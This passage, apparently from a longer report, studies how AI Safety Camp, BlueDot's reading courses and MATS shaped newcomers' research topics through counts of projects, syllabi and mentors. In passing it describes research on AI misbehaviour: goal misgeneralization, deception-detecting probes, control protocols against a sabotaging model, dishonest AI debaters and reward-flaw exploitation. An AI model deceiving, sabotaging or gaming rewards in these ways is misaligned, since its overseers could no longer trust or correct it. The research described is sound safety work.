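AI Safety Camp's leads need much less experience than its mentors did, but they have to take part in the project, while mentors often supervised from a distance. For the 2026 edition, the camp asked leads for at least ten hours a week. Tristan Williams led a 2024 project on whether letters and calls from constituents influence members of Congress. He thought he probably had too little experience to lead a project at SPAR, another mentored program, but the camp had judged him largely on his idea.

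### Counting the projects

The organisers keep a public list of the papers, posts and software that have come out of the camp, and they ask readers to add anything missing. Counting the rows for each edition mostly measures how much each team wrote. For example, one 2022 team, which studied why networks develop separate modules, fills four rows.

Counting teams solves that problem, but the list is also incomplete, and the gaps aren't random. It omits two of the six teams from 2021, both of which worked on interpretability. For 2023, it has ten of the 14 teams that AI Safety Camp reports, and one of the missing teams drafted text for the safety standards that will support the EU AI Act. Coverage is worst for 2024. On the fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen reports 32 projects for 2025, 19% more than the year before, which implies about 27 projects in 2024, and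 the list has 16.

The list also includes work that the camp did little to bring about. The organisers note that Adam Shimi, whose 2020 team wrote a long series of posts on what makes a system goal-directed, would probably have written about as much without the camp.

The table below fills some of the gaps with the camp's own summaries of the 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions, and follows these rules:

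- A team counts once, in the edition where it formed, however much it produced. Posts that one person wrote outside a team don't count.
- Each team has one topic, which depends on the question it asked and not on the kind of model it used. A team that tried to explain the inner workings of a game-playing agent therefore counts under interpretability.
- Value learning (working out what people want) shares a column with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Early teams often combined them.
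- Agent foundations gets the doubtful cases, such as learning agents in puzzles from decision theory, so its numbers are probably too high.
- "Other language-model work" means testing, training, defending or using language models, without mainly trying to explain their internals.
- Governance includes campaigning and scenarios of how AI could go wrong.

| Edition | Teams counted | Value learning and reinforcement learning | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Other language-model work | Governance and campaigning | Other |
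|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (2018) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (2019) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (2020) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (2021) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (2022) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (2022) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 (2023) | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 (2024) | 16 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
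| 10 (2025) | 27 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 11 (2026) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The 2026 row covers projects as AI Safety Camp advertised them, before any work had begun, and is missing a few of them. The count of zero for agent foundations that year could easily be one or two. Several early rows are too small to mean much on their own, and someone else applying the same rules would probably put a few teams in different categories.

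### From game-playing agents to language models

Of the 24 teams counted in the first five editions, 13 worked on value learning or reinforcement learning. Three of the four interpretability teams also studied the internals of reinforcement-learning agents. Only three teams worked on agent foundations, even counting doubtful cases, and one of the three produced a paper on decision theory for learning agents that later appeared at a major conference. None of the 24 seems to have worked on language models.

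Most of the camp's participants didn't choose agent foundations, although they were free to and MIRI was teaching it to newcomers in the same years. This suggests that the subject was prominent in entry programs around 2018 because MIRI ran one, and that newcomers in general weren't especially keen on it. The two programs may have attracted different people, though, since MIRI was looking for mathematicians.

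A 2021 project on "pessimistic" agents is a good example of what the early teams did. A reinforcement-learning agent has to try things to learn, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had described an agent that avoids this by assuming the worst about unfamiliar situations, but it was too demanding to compute except in very simple environments. The team built a cheaper version. Ordinary methods score each action by the average reward that the agent expects from it. The team's agent used a low estimate from the range of likely values, so that actions it knew little about looked bad, and it could ask a safe mentor for help. The team tested it on a small grid with cliffs around the edge. Over time the agent stopped asking for help and did better than its mentor, and it never fell off. (Another team that year found agents that stayed competent but pursued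 the wrong goal, which became the camp's best-known paper.)

Projects like this suited a small team with a few months to work, because the environments were free and small, and the team could show at the end whether its agent had worked.

Language models were a rare topic at first and later became the main one. In 2022, one team worked on them, as tools for alignment researchers. In 2023, five of 13 teams worked on language models, counting one that studied how a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) solves mazes. The two columns for interpretability and other language-model work contain ten of the 16 teams in 2024 and 15 of 27 in 2025. Value learning and reinforcement learning together account for only three of the 53 projects in the last two editions.

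The timing suggests that the new format didn't cause the change in topics. Mentors took over the choice of topics at the start of 2022, and that year's teams still looked much like earlier ones, although there were only six. The larger shift came in 2023. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, a dated index of posts about the camp, lists the announcement of that year's edition on 6 January, about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Research leads also replaced mentors that year, so the changes in format and topics are hard to separate. But leads had no obvious reason to prefer language models more than participants would have by then. Most likely, participants, mentors and leads were all reacting to the same thing. No edition since 2021 has let participants choose freely, so nobody can check what they would have picked.

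### How much mentors decided

Steiner interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022, all from editions in which the teams had chosen their own topics. He found that mentors had mattered less than he expected. Unless a mentor put in a lot of time, which most didn't, the participants made the decisions, and the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

The topic may not have been very important to participants either. They picked projects that excited them, but everyone Steiner asked said the camp was short and they hadn't been as ambitious as they could have been. They wanted to make something they could be proud of, and they often valued what they learned about themselves. Steiner estimated that 35% of the camp's purpose was letting people test whether research suited them, 30% was giving them something to show future employers and collaborators, and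 only 15% was the research. The coordinator broadly agreed with this estimate for the first five editions, though he thought Steiner had underrated the connections people made.

Mentors could still influence a project through their published work. Two of the six teams in 2021 had a research mentor, and both were extending their mentor's papers. Cohen mentored the pessimism team. Peter Vamplew mentored a team that studied agents that have to balance several goals, and the team used his method as the baseline to beat. Under that edition's rules, both teams should have chosen their topic before their mentor, but if a team picks a topic because of a paper, the paper's author has already had a large influence on the choice.

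Even after mentors began to set the problems, they had limited control over the research. In the first edition with mentor-set problems, half or more of the teams moved away from the angles their mentors had planned. The coordinator thought more mentor involvement would probably produce more useful research overall, at least within established approaches, but he also expected it to make important new ways of thinking less likely.

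Projects have continued to drift from their original topics under research leads, even though leads work alongside their teams. A 2023 team set out to study variations on an algorithm for "soft optimisation", which means pursuing a goal only up to a point so that a badly specified goal does less damage, but it spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents. For 2025, AI Safety Camp advertised a project on whether language models learn to exploit flaws in their training rewards by reading descriptions of those flaws. According to AI Safety Camp's published results, the same lead's team instead measured whether larger models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and found that larger and more capable models did.

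A third 2025 team drifted from AI control to interpretability because it chose the part of the problem it could finish, which supports Steiner's argument about fixed deadlines. Its members decided that control experiments need a lot of infrastructure, so they began by testing whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect deception. The probes did about as well as a language model acting as judge. The team had a workshop paper within about six weeks and started building a control experiment only near the end.

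Deadlines don't rule out theory, though. The 2025 edition lasted about three months, and three of its 27 counted teams worked on agent foundations, or about 11%, compared with roughly 1% in the wider field. Abram Demski led one of these teams and taught his own research on when an agent can trust another agent, or a later version of itself, which is close to the problem of Vingean reflection in MIRI's 2015 agenda. He gave weekly talks and met each of his four students every week. They helped him revise a paper, which two of them co-authored. The students didn't need a finished result of their own because they were contributing to existing research. Another of the three teams extended a mathematical framework by Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher behind logical induction.

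### Where the leads come from

The organisers' policy is not to choose between agendas, as Linda Linsefors, who was then leaving the organising team, explained in the comments on Ellen's page. Projects have to meet a minimum standard, which includes a sensible account of how the work would reduce risk, and the organisers are strictest about rejecting anything harmful. Any project that meets the standard goes ahead. The format expands easily, so projects haven't had to compete with each other. Applicants face much more competition. For 2025 the camp received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, for 32 projects.

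Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and led a project in 2025, thought the organisers should filter projects more. They leave participants to judge which directions are worth pursuing, which he thought was too much to ask of people new to the field. He wanted them to require a strong theory of impact for each project, and Linsefors replied that they already require one that makes sense. Months earlier she had defended the weaker projects to a donor, arguing that many more people want to work on AI safety than there are places for them, and that many of them would learn more on a mediocre project than on their own. Both positions are reasonable, but Leong is concerned with what newcomers learn to regard as good research, while Linsefors was comparing the camp with no program at all. Leong's worry matters more if programs pass on agendas as well as skills.

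Because the filter is so light, the topics depend on who applies to lead, and many of those people have taken part before. Of the 26 projects counted for 2026, at least ten had a lead who had been on a team in 2025, usually as an ordinary member. Karl von Wendt, a novelist, took part in 2022 and led a team the next year that wrote stories about how AI could escape human control. Benjamin Kolb was in the 2023 soft optimisation team, worked on a related design in 2024 and led his own soft optimisation project in 2025. By then the work had moved from philosophy to experiments, and his team's methods did better than the standard approach in tests on both agents and language models.

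Under the new format, some topics still come from people who aren't established researchers. Participants from one year can propose projects the next, and a topic may last for several editions because one person stays interested in it. Groups also bring their own topics to the camp. Groundless Alignment, a research group with an unconventional view of how people should relate to AI, recruited for three tracks at the 2026 edition.

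The camp clearly grew, from six teams in 2021 to 14 in 2023 and about 27 in 2024. When participants had to agree on a topic, a minority interest could lose out within each team. A lead needs only a few people who share the interest, and they are easier to find among hundreds of applicants. This probably explains why agent foundations did better in 2024 and 2025 than in the years when participants chose the topics, although it was never a large topic.

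### The Stop/Pause AI projects

The organisers have influenced the mix of topics most through projects that aim to slow down or stop AI development, which the camp groups under "Stop/Pause AI". According to Ellen, who coordinates these projects, the camp had about five of them in 2024 and about five in 2025, alongside roughly five times as many others.

The 2025 projects included a growth plan for PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of dangerous AI systems, and a course on legal loopholes that AI companies could exploit. Another team studied the supply chains for AI training to find points where governments could intervene. Members of the Stop AI campaign made short videos and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, and reported talking to thousands of people. Much of this is activism rather than research, so the table's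 governance column isn't directly comparable with counts of governance papers or staff.

Ellen had asked for such projects in August 2024 in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, arguing that companies were scaling up AI recklessly and using safety researchers to make their products look safe. The camp usually had a lead before it offered a topic, but that October it advertised the supply-chain project and the Stop AI campaign before either had one. Whoever came up with these two topics, the camp's decision to offer them didn't depend on the people who eventually led them.

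Ellen was also interested in the subject before the heading appeared. The only new team listed for the autumn 2022 edition was Forrest Landry's, which argued that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) safe in the long run. Ellen led a team on the same argument in 2023. In 2025 he led another, supervised by Landry, that tried to express part of the argument mathematically. The team had advertised a possible proof that such systems can't be contained, but produced a first attempt to identify what determines how hard an AI agent is to control.

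Linsefors, another organiser, supported the Stop/Pause projects because she didn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time, and had suggested listing them first on the website to draw attention to them. But unlike Ellen, she thought technical research was still worth doing. Austin Chen, a donor, was reluctant to fund this part of the program because he found the stop/pause framing polarising and thought getting advanced AI sooner might be good. Ellen answered that slowing down would give alignment researchers more time and didn't have to divide people. AI Safety Camp now lets donors earmark larger gifts for one area, such as Stop/Pause organising or interpretability.

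By 2026, governance and campaigning was the largest category, with 11 of the 26 projects, while interpretability had three. Five of the 11 were campaign work, including a YouTube channel, local organising for Stop AI and a model of how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI. Most of the other six were about policy or public influence over how companies use AI, such as a simulated market in permits for large training runs.

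The rest of the field was also paying more attention to governance by then, so some of these leads would probably have proposed the same projects without encouragement. This wider trend explains the campaigning less well, because conference papers and company research contain almost nothing like it, and it became a regular part of the camp after one of the organisers asked for it.

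## Reading courses and coding bootcamps

AI Safety Camp can run a project on almost any topic if someone offers to lead it. But everyone on a reading course follows the same syllabus, so whoever writes it has to decide which topics make up the field. Successive versions of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the best-known course of this kind, show how those decisions changed.

### How the course began

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers often couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student there, offered to write a curriculum that would introduce the subject in a sensible order. Leaders of ten local AI safety groups tried it in early 2021. That summer Effective Altruism Cambridge, a group interested in how to do the most good, ran it online for 168 participants with 28 facilitators.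 The organisers later founded BlueDot Impact to run this and similar courses.

Ngo mostly compiled existing papers, posts and videos, whereas an earlier project, RAISE, had tried to write its own teaching material and failed. One of the people behind RAISE later concluded that this was the main difference between the two projects. Compiling was quicker, but it depended on finding readings that beginners could follow.

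In the late 2022 version, participants spent about two hours a week on core readings and an exercise, then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. After seven weeks, they had four weeks for a small project. Ngo didn't try to teach programming or machine learning, and sent people who wanted those skills to other courses.

### The time given to each agenda

The table below counts the weeks spent on each agenda in eight versions. It leaves out project weeks and the optional introduction to machine learning. Where a week covers several agendas, the table splits it equally between them. "Background" means progress in AI, arguments about its risks, and training from human feedback, which some versions teach separately and others include in the weeks on risk.

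The first row comes from *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which its compilers adapted from an early syllabus in about 2021. It has two weeks on how AI could cause a catastrophe, and both have the same exercises, so the compilers probably split one week in two. Reynolds (2023), a facilitator, recorded the early 2023 readings in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, and *Template Session Plans* (2024) lists most of the March 2024 sessions. The last two rows cover an anonymous *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), which are other organisers' courses on the same model.

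| Version | Weeks | Background | Scalable oversight | Interpretability | Control and robustness | Evaluations and red-teaming | Governance | Agent foundations | Careers and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 (adapted) | 8 | 5 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Early 2022 | 7 | 4 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Late 2022 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Early 2023 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (default) | 0 (1 as alternative) | 0 |
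| March 2024 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| June 2024 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring 2025 (anonymous) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Spring 2026 (MIT) | 8 | 4 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The course never focused on agent foundations. It spent at most half a week on the subject, unless a 2023 group chose the alternative week, and its first version appeared a year after MIRI had stopped teaching newcomers. Every version spent three to five weeks on background common to all research agendas, which left about four weeks for everything else. Each new topic therefore took time from an older one or made the course longer.

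Interpretability got its own week in late 2022 and has never had more than one. Coverage of governance has not risen steadily either, partly because a separate course, announced in *AI Governance Course*, took over much of the subject starting in 2022.

For early 2022, Ngo set about 60 minutes of core reading on interpretability, 55 on agent foundations and 125 on governance. By late 2022, interpretability had risen to 95 minutes, while agent foundations had fallen to 25 to 30 and governance to 50. The cut in governance is less dramatic than it looks, because a single hour-long reading made up almost half of the earlier total.

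BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, doesn't divide neatly into weeks. It lists feedback training, mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and red-teaming, control, and scalable oversight, but not agent foundations.

### How the readings changed

The weekly headings changed less than the readings under them. In early 2022, the week on learning from humans covered inverse reinforcement learning, which is a form of value learning, and a cooperative version in which the person tries to help the system find out what they want. By late 2022 both were optional, and participants read about language models that follow instructions, write critiques to help people notice flaws in a text, and generate attacks on other language models. AI Safety Camp's teams moved from value learning to language models at almost the same time, though different people chose their topics.

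The week on misaligned goals changed in a similar way. In early 2022 participants learned about inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on, from a theoretical 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In late 2022 Ngo made that paper optional and assigned experiments on goal misgeneralization by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which had begun at AI Safety Camp in 2021. One of their agents learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran skilfully to the right-hand end. The new reading covered the same worry but gave beginners an example, and one of the week's exercises was to design another.

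Scalable oversight had its own week in every version until 2026, when MIT combined it with control. The early versions centred on breaking a task into parts that people can check. In one assigned study, a model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, and so on, so that its supervisors could judge each step without reading the whole book. Another method, debate between AI systems, rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. Participants also read about a serious problem with debate, which is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that the judge can't find the flaw without checking an unmanageable number of smaller claims.

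In *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*, the newer core readings for this week are experiments with language models. One tests whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to more truthful answers. Another tests whether a strong model can learn to outperform the weaker model that labels its training data.

Agent foundations got steadily less time. By late 2022 participants read the first part of an introduction to embedded agency and a choice of one short piece on logical induction, causation or the incentives of learning agents. Critch's proof about cooperation between bounded programs was optional. Ngo told participants that agent foundations was less closely connected to existing systems than the other approaches, and that people disagreed about how relevant it was to deep learning.

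In early 2023, groups could choose between governance and agent foundations for their last week. Reynolds preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations, which came with about 100 minutes of reading, more than any earlier version of the course had offered on the subject. Some participants were therefore still interested in it, but one group's choice is weak evidence of how common that interest was.

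### Why BlueDot changed the syllabus

BlueDot didn't run the alignment course between the early 2023 round and March 2024, when it returned without the sessions on agent foundations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*, BlueDot later acknowledged the omission by publishing short introductions to agent foundations and two other areas left out of the October 2024 course. The other two were developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, and shard theory, which treats a trained agent as a bundle of drives that different situations bring out. One person who was tempted to design a replacement course in conceptual alignment still thought the decision reasonable, because advanced AI might arrive too soon for agent foundations to help and many beginners would wonder why they were studying it.

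Putting a subject in the optional readings effectively removes it for most participants. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any given optional resource.

For June 2024 BlueDot added a session on robustness, unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) and control. BlueDot Impact (2024) gave several reasons:

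- Control had been in the session on technical governance, where it was slightly out of place and took time from governance.
- Researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning, participants had asked about them, and both could help prevent misuse and loss of control.
- Most of BlueDot's courses had eight sessions and this one had seven.

The second reason is consistent with organizers following the field and responding to participants. The other two concern scheduling, and either could have led to the same session even if the field had not changed.

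*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that every resource in the new session got an average rating above 4 out of 5, but participants saw control as the session's less relevant topic. BlueDot considered dropping control because later sessions didn't build on it, few good introductions existed, and people could easily learn it afterwards. The extra week also seemed to lower attendance. Two years later, control is one of the five areas on BlueDot's course page, so any removal was temporary.

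Two of the reasons for nearly dropping control were about teaching, and similar considerations shaped other sessions. BlueDot wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight because it thought no good one existed, and it asked other people to write better introductions to mechanistic interpretability. In June 2024, interpretability had the highest ratings of any session but also drew the most complaints, mainly that the readings were too hard. Several people wanted two sessions on it, and BlueDot would have given it more time if it had gone by popularity alone.

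The course also covered a rather narrow part of the field. In one count of conference papers, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, yet in 2024 BlueDot still described it as missing from the course. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* shows that by 2022 other organisers had built a course around robustness, monitoring and alignment, with programming assignments on attacking models, spotting unusual inputs and detecting hidden malicious behaviour (Trojans). Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, concentrated instead on the arguments and methods discussed at AI companies and safety organisations. Each course reflected the part of existing research that its designer knew and valued.

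### How long topics took to reach the syllabus

The time between a topic's first influential paper and its arrival in the course gives a rough lag. Choosing the first paper is partly a matter of judgement, and counting from publication leaves out the months when researchers were already discussing the idea.

*Zoom In*, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in March 2020, is a natural starting point for measuring how long the circuits approach to interpretability took to enter the course. They traced how parts of an image-recognition network that respond to simple features combine into parts that respond to more complex ones. The paper was optional in the adapted 2021 list and had become a core reading by October 2021, about 19 months after publication. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the course didn't exist until 2021. The course didn't have a full week on interpretability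 until more than two and a half years after the paper. Both delays would be more than two years longer if measured from Olah's 2017 work on visualising what individual neurons respond to.

Goal misgeneralization took about as long. Langosco and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2021, it was a core reading by late 2022, and the topic had its own week in early 2023. The course had covered the older theoretical version of the problem from the start, so the lag applies only to the experiments.

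Control reached courses much faster. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, posted *AI Control* in December 2023. They tested ways to safely use a capable but possibly hostile model to write code, such as having a weaker, trusted model check its work for sabotage. BlueDot was teaching control within about four months and put it in a session title after six months. Participants in its March 2024 course also explored the output of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Anthropic had published its influential paper on using them with language models in October 2023.

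The lag therefore seems to have fallen from about a year and a half to a few months, most likely because BlueDot ran three rounds of the course in 2024 and revised the material each time. It also had staff that year who could write an introduction when none existed. But a topic taught early may not have good explanations yet, which was one of the problems with control.

Evaluations were slower to enter the courses. The three main evaluation organisations date from 2023, but neither of BlueDot's 2024 versions had a session devoted to the subject. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* covers it in the last week, alongside policy and careers, and the previous week's core reading on red-teaming includes a test of whether language models can carry out realistic tasks on their own. Ngo's project ideas for late 2022 had already included writing tests for capabilities that would make an AI system an existential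 risk, but this was one of many suggestions for a project of 10 to 15 hours.

### Bootcamps and reusable exercises

Redwood Research's ML for Alignment Bootcamp taught the engineering skills that Ngo's course left out. Callum McDougall drew heavily on it when he designed the curriculum for another program, ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), according to *AI Alignment Cohort* (2024) from C4AI, the research community of the AI company Cohere. C4AI researchers then based their own course on ARENA's and ran it from July to September 2024, with readings and two weekly sessions.

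Coding exercises are slow to write because someone has to check that the code runs and that a beginner can solve the problem, so organisers have good reason to reuse them. Jones reported that some of BlueDot's participants wanted more hands-on technical work. BlueDot wrote some optional exercises and also pointed people to ARENA for mechanistic interpretability. One bootcamp designer's choices can therefore shape several later programs, including some whose organisers never considered the alternatives.

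C4AI named Neel Nanda's open-source material on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers as overlapping with its course. Nanda also mentored at MATS. Thousands of people can work through a good set of exercises, which probably helps explain why interpretability is so common in technical courses. For agent foundations, Ngo's late 2022 project list included Scott Garrabrant's set of problems on fixed points, which train mathematical skills but don't lead to a working program.

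### Alignment 201 and MATS mentors

Ngo also wrote a follow-up course, Alignment 201, for people who had finished the first one and had studied deep learning and reinforcement learning. It had five weeks on shared topics, including interpretability and preventing misgeneralization. For the next two weeks, participants chose one of three tracks:

- eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer
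- agent foundations
- the science of deep learning

They spent the last two weeks reviewing the literature or writing a project proposal. Advanced students could still study agent foundations while its share of the introductory course was shrinking. Ngo advised most future researchers to get more machine-learning experience before reading the whole curriculum, and said their own engineering or research projects should usually come first.

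MATS's use of Alignment 201 in the summer of 2023 is a useful test of whether a syllabus or a mentor has more influence on what newcomers study. The 69 scholars who began the program spent most of June on remote training before the main research phase, and MATS offered them four discussion sessions on the course with a teaching assistant. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the program for MATS, found that around 25% of scholars attended none of the sessions and only around 15% attended all four. They thought this was probably because many mentors had set reading lists in their own subjects, and some had explicitly told scholars to make Alignment 201 a lower priority.

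MATS wanted scholars to understand research outside their own streams, while mentors wanted them ready to start work. When these goals competed for the same few weeks, the mentors' goal usually took priority. Scholars had good reason to follow their mentors, because some mentors would decide after the training phase who could continue. By the end of the program, 61% of scholars credited their mentor with at least half of the program's value to them, while scholars' self-rated breadth of knowledge had risen by only 1.75 points on a ten-point scale.

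About three-quarters of scholars went to at least one session, and some may have read the material on their own or already known it, so the attendance figures don't show that scholars learned nothing from the course. But their later projects didn't match the syllabus closely. About a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of worrying behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. Evaluations had no week of their own in that year's introductory course or in Alignment 201, so scholars were working on them well before most courses gave them a session.

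### Did the course move the field forward?

People at BlueDot have claimed that the course helped drive alignment and AI governance forward. They say it brought thousands of technical people into alignment and helped policymakers catch up, and that they often heard it had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. They could mean that the course advanced the ideas in these fields, or that it increased the number and knowledge of the people in them.

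The evidence doesn't support the first version. Every agenda in the table had published work behind it before it got a session, as expected in a course compiled from existing readings. Some projects may have contributed new results, but they were a small part of the course, and those in early 2023 were mostly about topics such as career planning. BlueDot concluded that participants should do research and redesigned the project phase for 2024. The share of participants submitting projects that judges rated as high quality then rose from 15% in March to 28% in June.

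The second version is more plausible but hard to test. According to BlueDot Impact, it had trained 3,500 people in 110 countries by the time it merged its websites, including those who took its biosecurity courses. The 2025 headcount found only about 1,100 people working in the whole field, so most graduates can't have gone into it full-time. It is unknown how many of those who did would have entered the field without the course. Participants had applied because they were already interested, and most had read a book or several blog posts on the subject. BlueDot accepts that this makes the course's effect impossible to isolate.

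Participants' reports are encouraging but weak evidence. Survey respondents from the summer 2021 course said they were, on average, 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety after taking it. Only 83 of the 168 participants responded, however, and they estimated their earlier likelihood from memory. Such recollections can be too favorable. People at BlueDot recalled completion rates of 75 to 80%, while Jones estimated that 44% of participants attended the last discussion session in early 2023. His estimate for March 2024, after BlueDot had reworked the course, was 74%.

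Jones thought the course's participants learned about the field very well, but that BlueDot was doing only an okay job on their motivation and skills. Many still didn't grasp the arguments about catastrophic risk, and many struggled with critical thinking, writing and judging research ideas, the skills that hiring managers told BlueDot were missing. One facilitator doubted whether the techniques in the course helped anyone address the fundamental problems of alignment.

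MIRI, 80,000 Hours and the Center for Human-Compatible AI all had public reading guides by 2017, before the course began. The course gave newcomers a shorter path, a deadline and other people to talk to. In March 2024, half of those who answered BlueDot's end-of-course survey named the group discussions among the most valuable parts.

BlueDot's clearest influence is on what other groups teach. TAISI (2025), an AI safety group in Toronto, describes its fellowship's reading list as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. The list has weeks on scalable oversight; robustness, unlearning and control; mechanistic interpretability; and technical governance. Like BlueDot's curriculum, it has no week on agent foundations or evaluations.

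## MATS: how mentors are chosen and what their scholars worked on

MATS has largely given up teaching all its scholars the same course. In the winter of 2023–24 it replaced Alignment 201, which many scholars had skipped the summer before, with seven weekly discussions about AI safety strategy. The median scholar attended four, more than half would have preferred fewer, and MATS planned to make the discussions opt-in for the next cohort. Scholars therefore do most of their in-depth learning with their own mentors, whom MATS chooses again for each cohort.

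The program's name changes roughly reflect where those choices led. In 2022 MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By late 2023 it stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and in 2026 it stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

### How MATS picks mentors

Researchers who want to mentor send in an expression of interest, and MATS's executive team decides. For summer 2023, according to Rocket and colleagues, the executive chiefly considered:

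- how much the research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI
- its "exploration value", roughly the chance that it would help the field change course if current approaches failed
- the person's experience in research and mentoring
- what they would do without MATS's support
- how supporting them and their scholars would shape the ideas and people in the wider field

The next winter MATS added the opinions of trusted experts about the person and the agenda.

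MATS treats its mentors as a portfolio of bets, some of which may fail, so the value of each mentor depends on whom it has already picked. It had about 60 scholars in a field that it estimated at about 500 technical researchers, and it worries that choosing too many mentors of one kind could accidentally shift the whole field. This suggests that MATS sees itself as shaping the field, not merely following it.

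MATS chooses mentors before scholars because its budget depends partly on how keen funders are on that cohort's mentors, and because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who could contribute to their projects.

Each mentor says how many scholars they would take at most. When MATS can't afford that many, the executive gives each place to the mentor whose next scholar it thinks would be most valuable. Suppose it values an experienced mentor's first four scholars at 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a newer mentor's first two at 8.5 and 4. With four places, the experienced mentor gets three and the newer one gets one. (The numbers are illustrative, since MATS relies on the executive's judgement.) An agenda can therefore gain places because its mentors are experienced and can supervise many people, even if nobody at MATS prefers that agenda. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google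 DeepMind, had 10 of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24.

### Who picks the scholars and the projects

In 2022 MATS asked each mentor for a set of questions to identify applicants they would be happy to supervise. Later mentors also set questions, some of them demanding. For winter 2023–24, David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Questions like these select for interest in the topic as well as ability.

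That winter, mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. The previous summer, one mentor took no scholars because no applicant met their standards.

Scholars have some say over what they work on. In Rocket and colleagues' survey, about a quarter had complete creative control over their research direction, about a quarter picked a project from a list or got one from their mentor, and the rest were in between. For winter 2022–23, MATS let people apply with their own research proposals instead of to a mentor, though it expected to be more selective with these applicants.

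Streams still vary widely in how much choice scholars have over their projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks whose mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the scholars. In the largest stream, which its mentors call the megastream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects, and scholars have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. A commenter on the 2022 announcement had proposed something similar, modeled on PhD programs that rotate students through several labs, arguing that being tied to one mentor from the start was a big risk for an applicant. Even in the megastream, scholars mostly choose among projects that established researchers want done.

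MATS has recently taken over more of the admissions work. In 2025 mentors still judged people primarily on the applications written for their own streams, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. The unsigned *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyses MATS's application data, describes how this changed for summer 2026:

1. About 2,200 people applied to broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short.
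2. MATS scored the remaining applicants, again with a language model as grader, and let about 600 continue.
3. Those applicants chose particular streams, and each stream ranked the people who had chosen it.
4. MATS made about 120 offers.

Mentors still choose their scholars, but MATS now narrows the pool first, using the same scoring formula for all the empirical streams.

The formula may suit some agendas better than others. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a companion to the unsigned analysis, estimates which scores predicted that a stream would rank an applicant. For interpretability streams, mathematics was the best predictor. With other scores equal, an applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked. For control and oversight streams, mathematics made little difference, and software engineering and soft skills mattered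 more. The interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, so these estimates are rough. The written conclusions also state that control and oversight streams weighed mathematics strongly against applicants, which contradicts the small positive figure in the analysis's table. If the broad pattern is right, a change in the mix of mentors also changes who gets in.

### Money or mentors' time?

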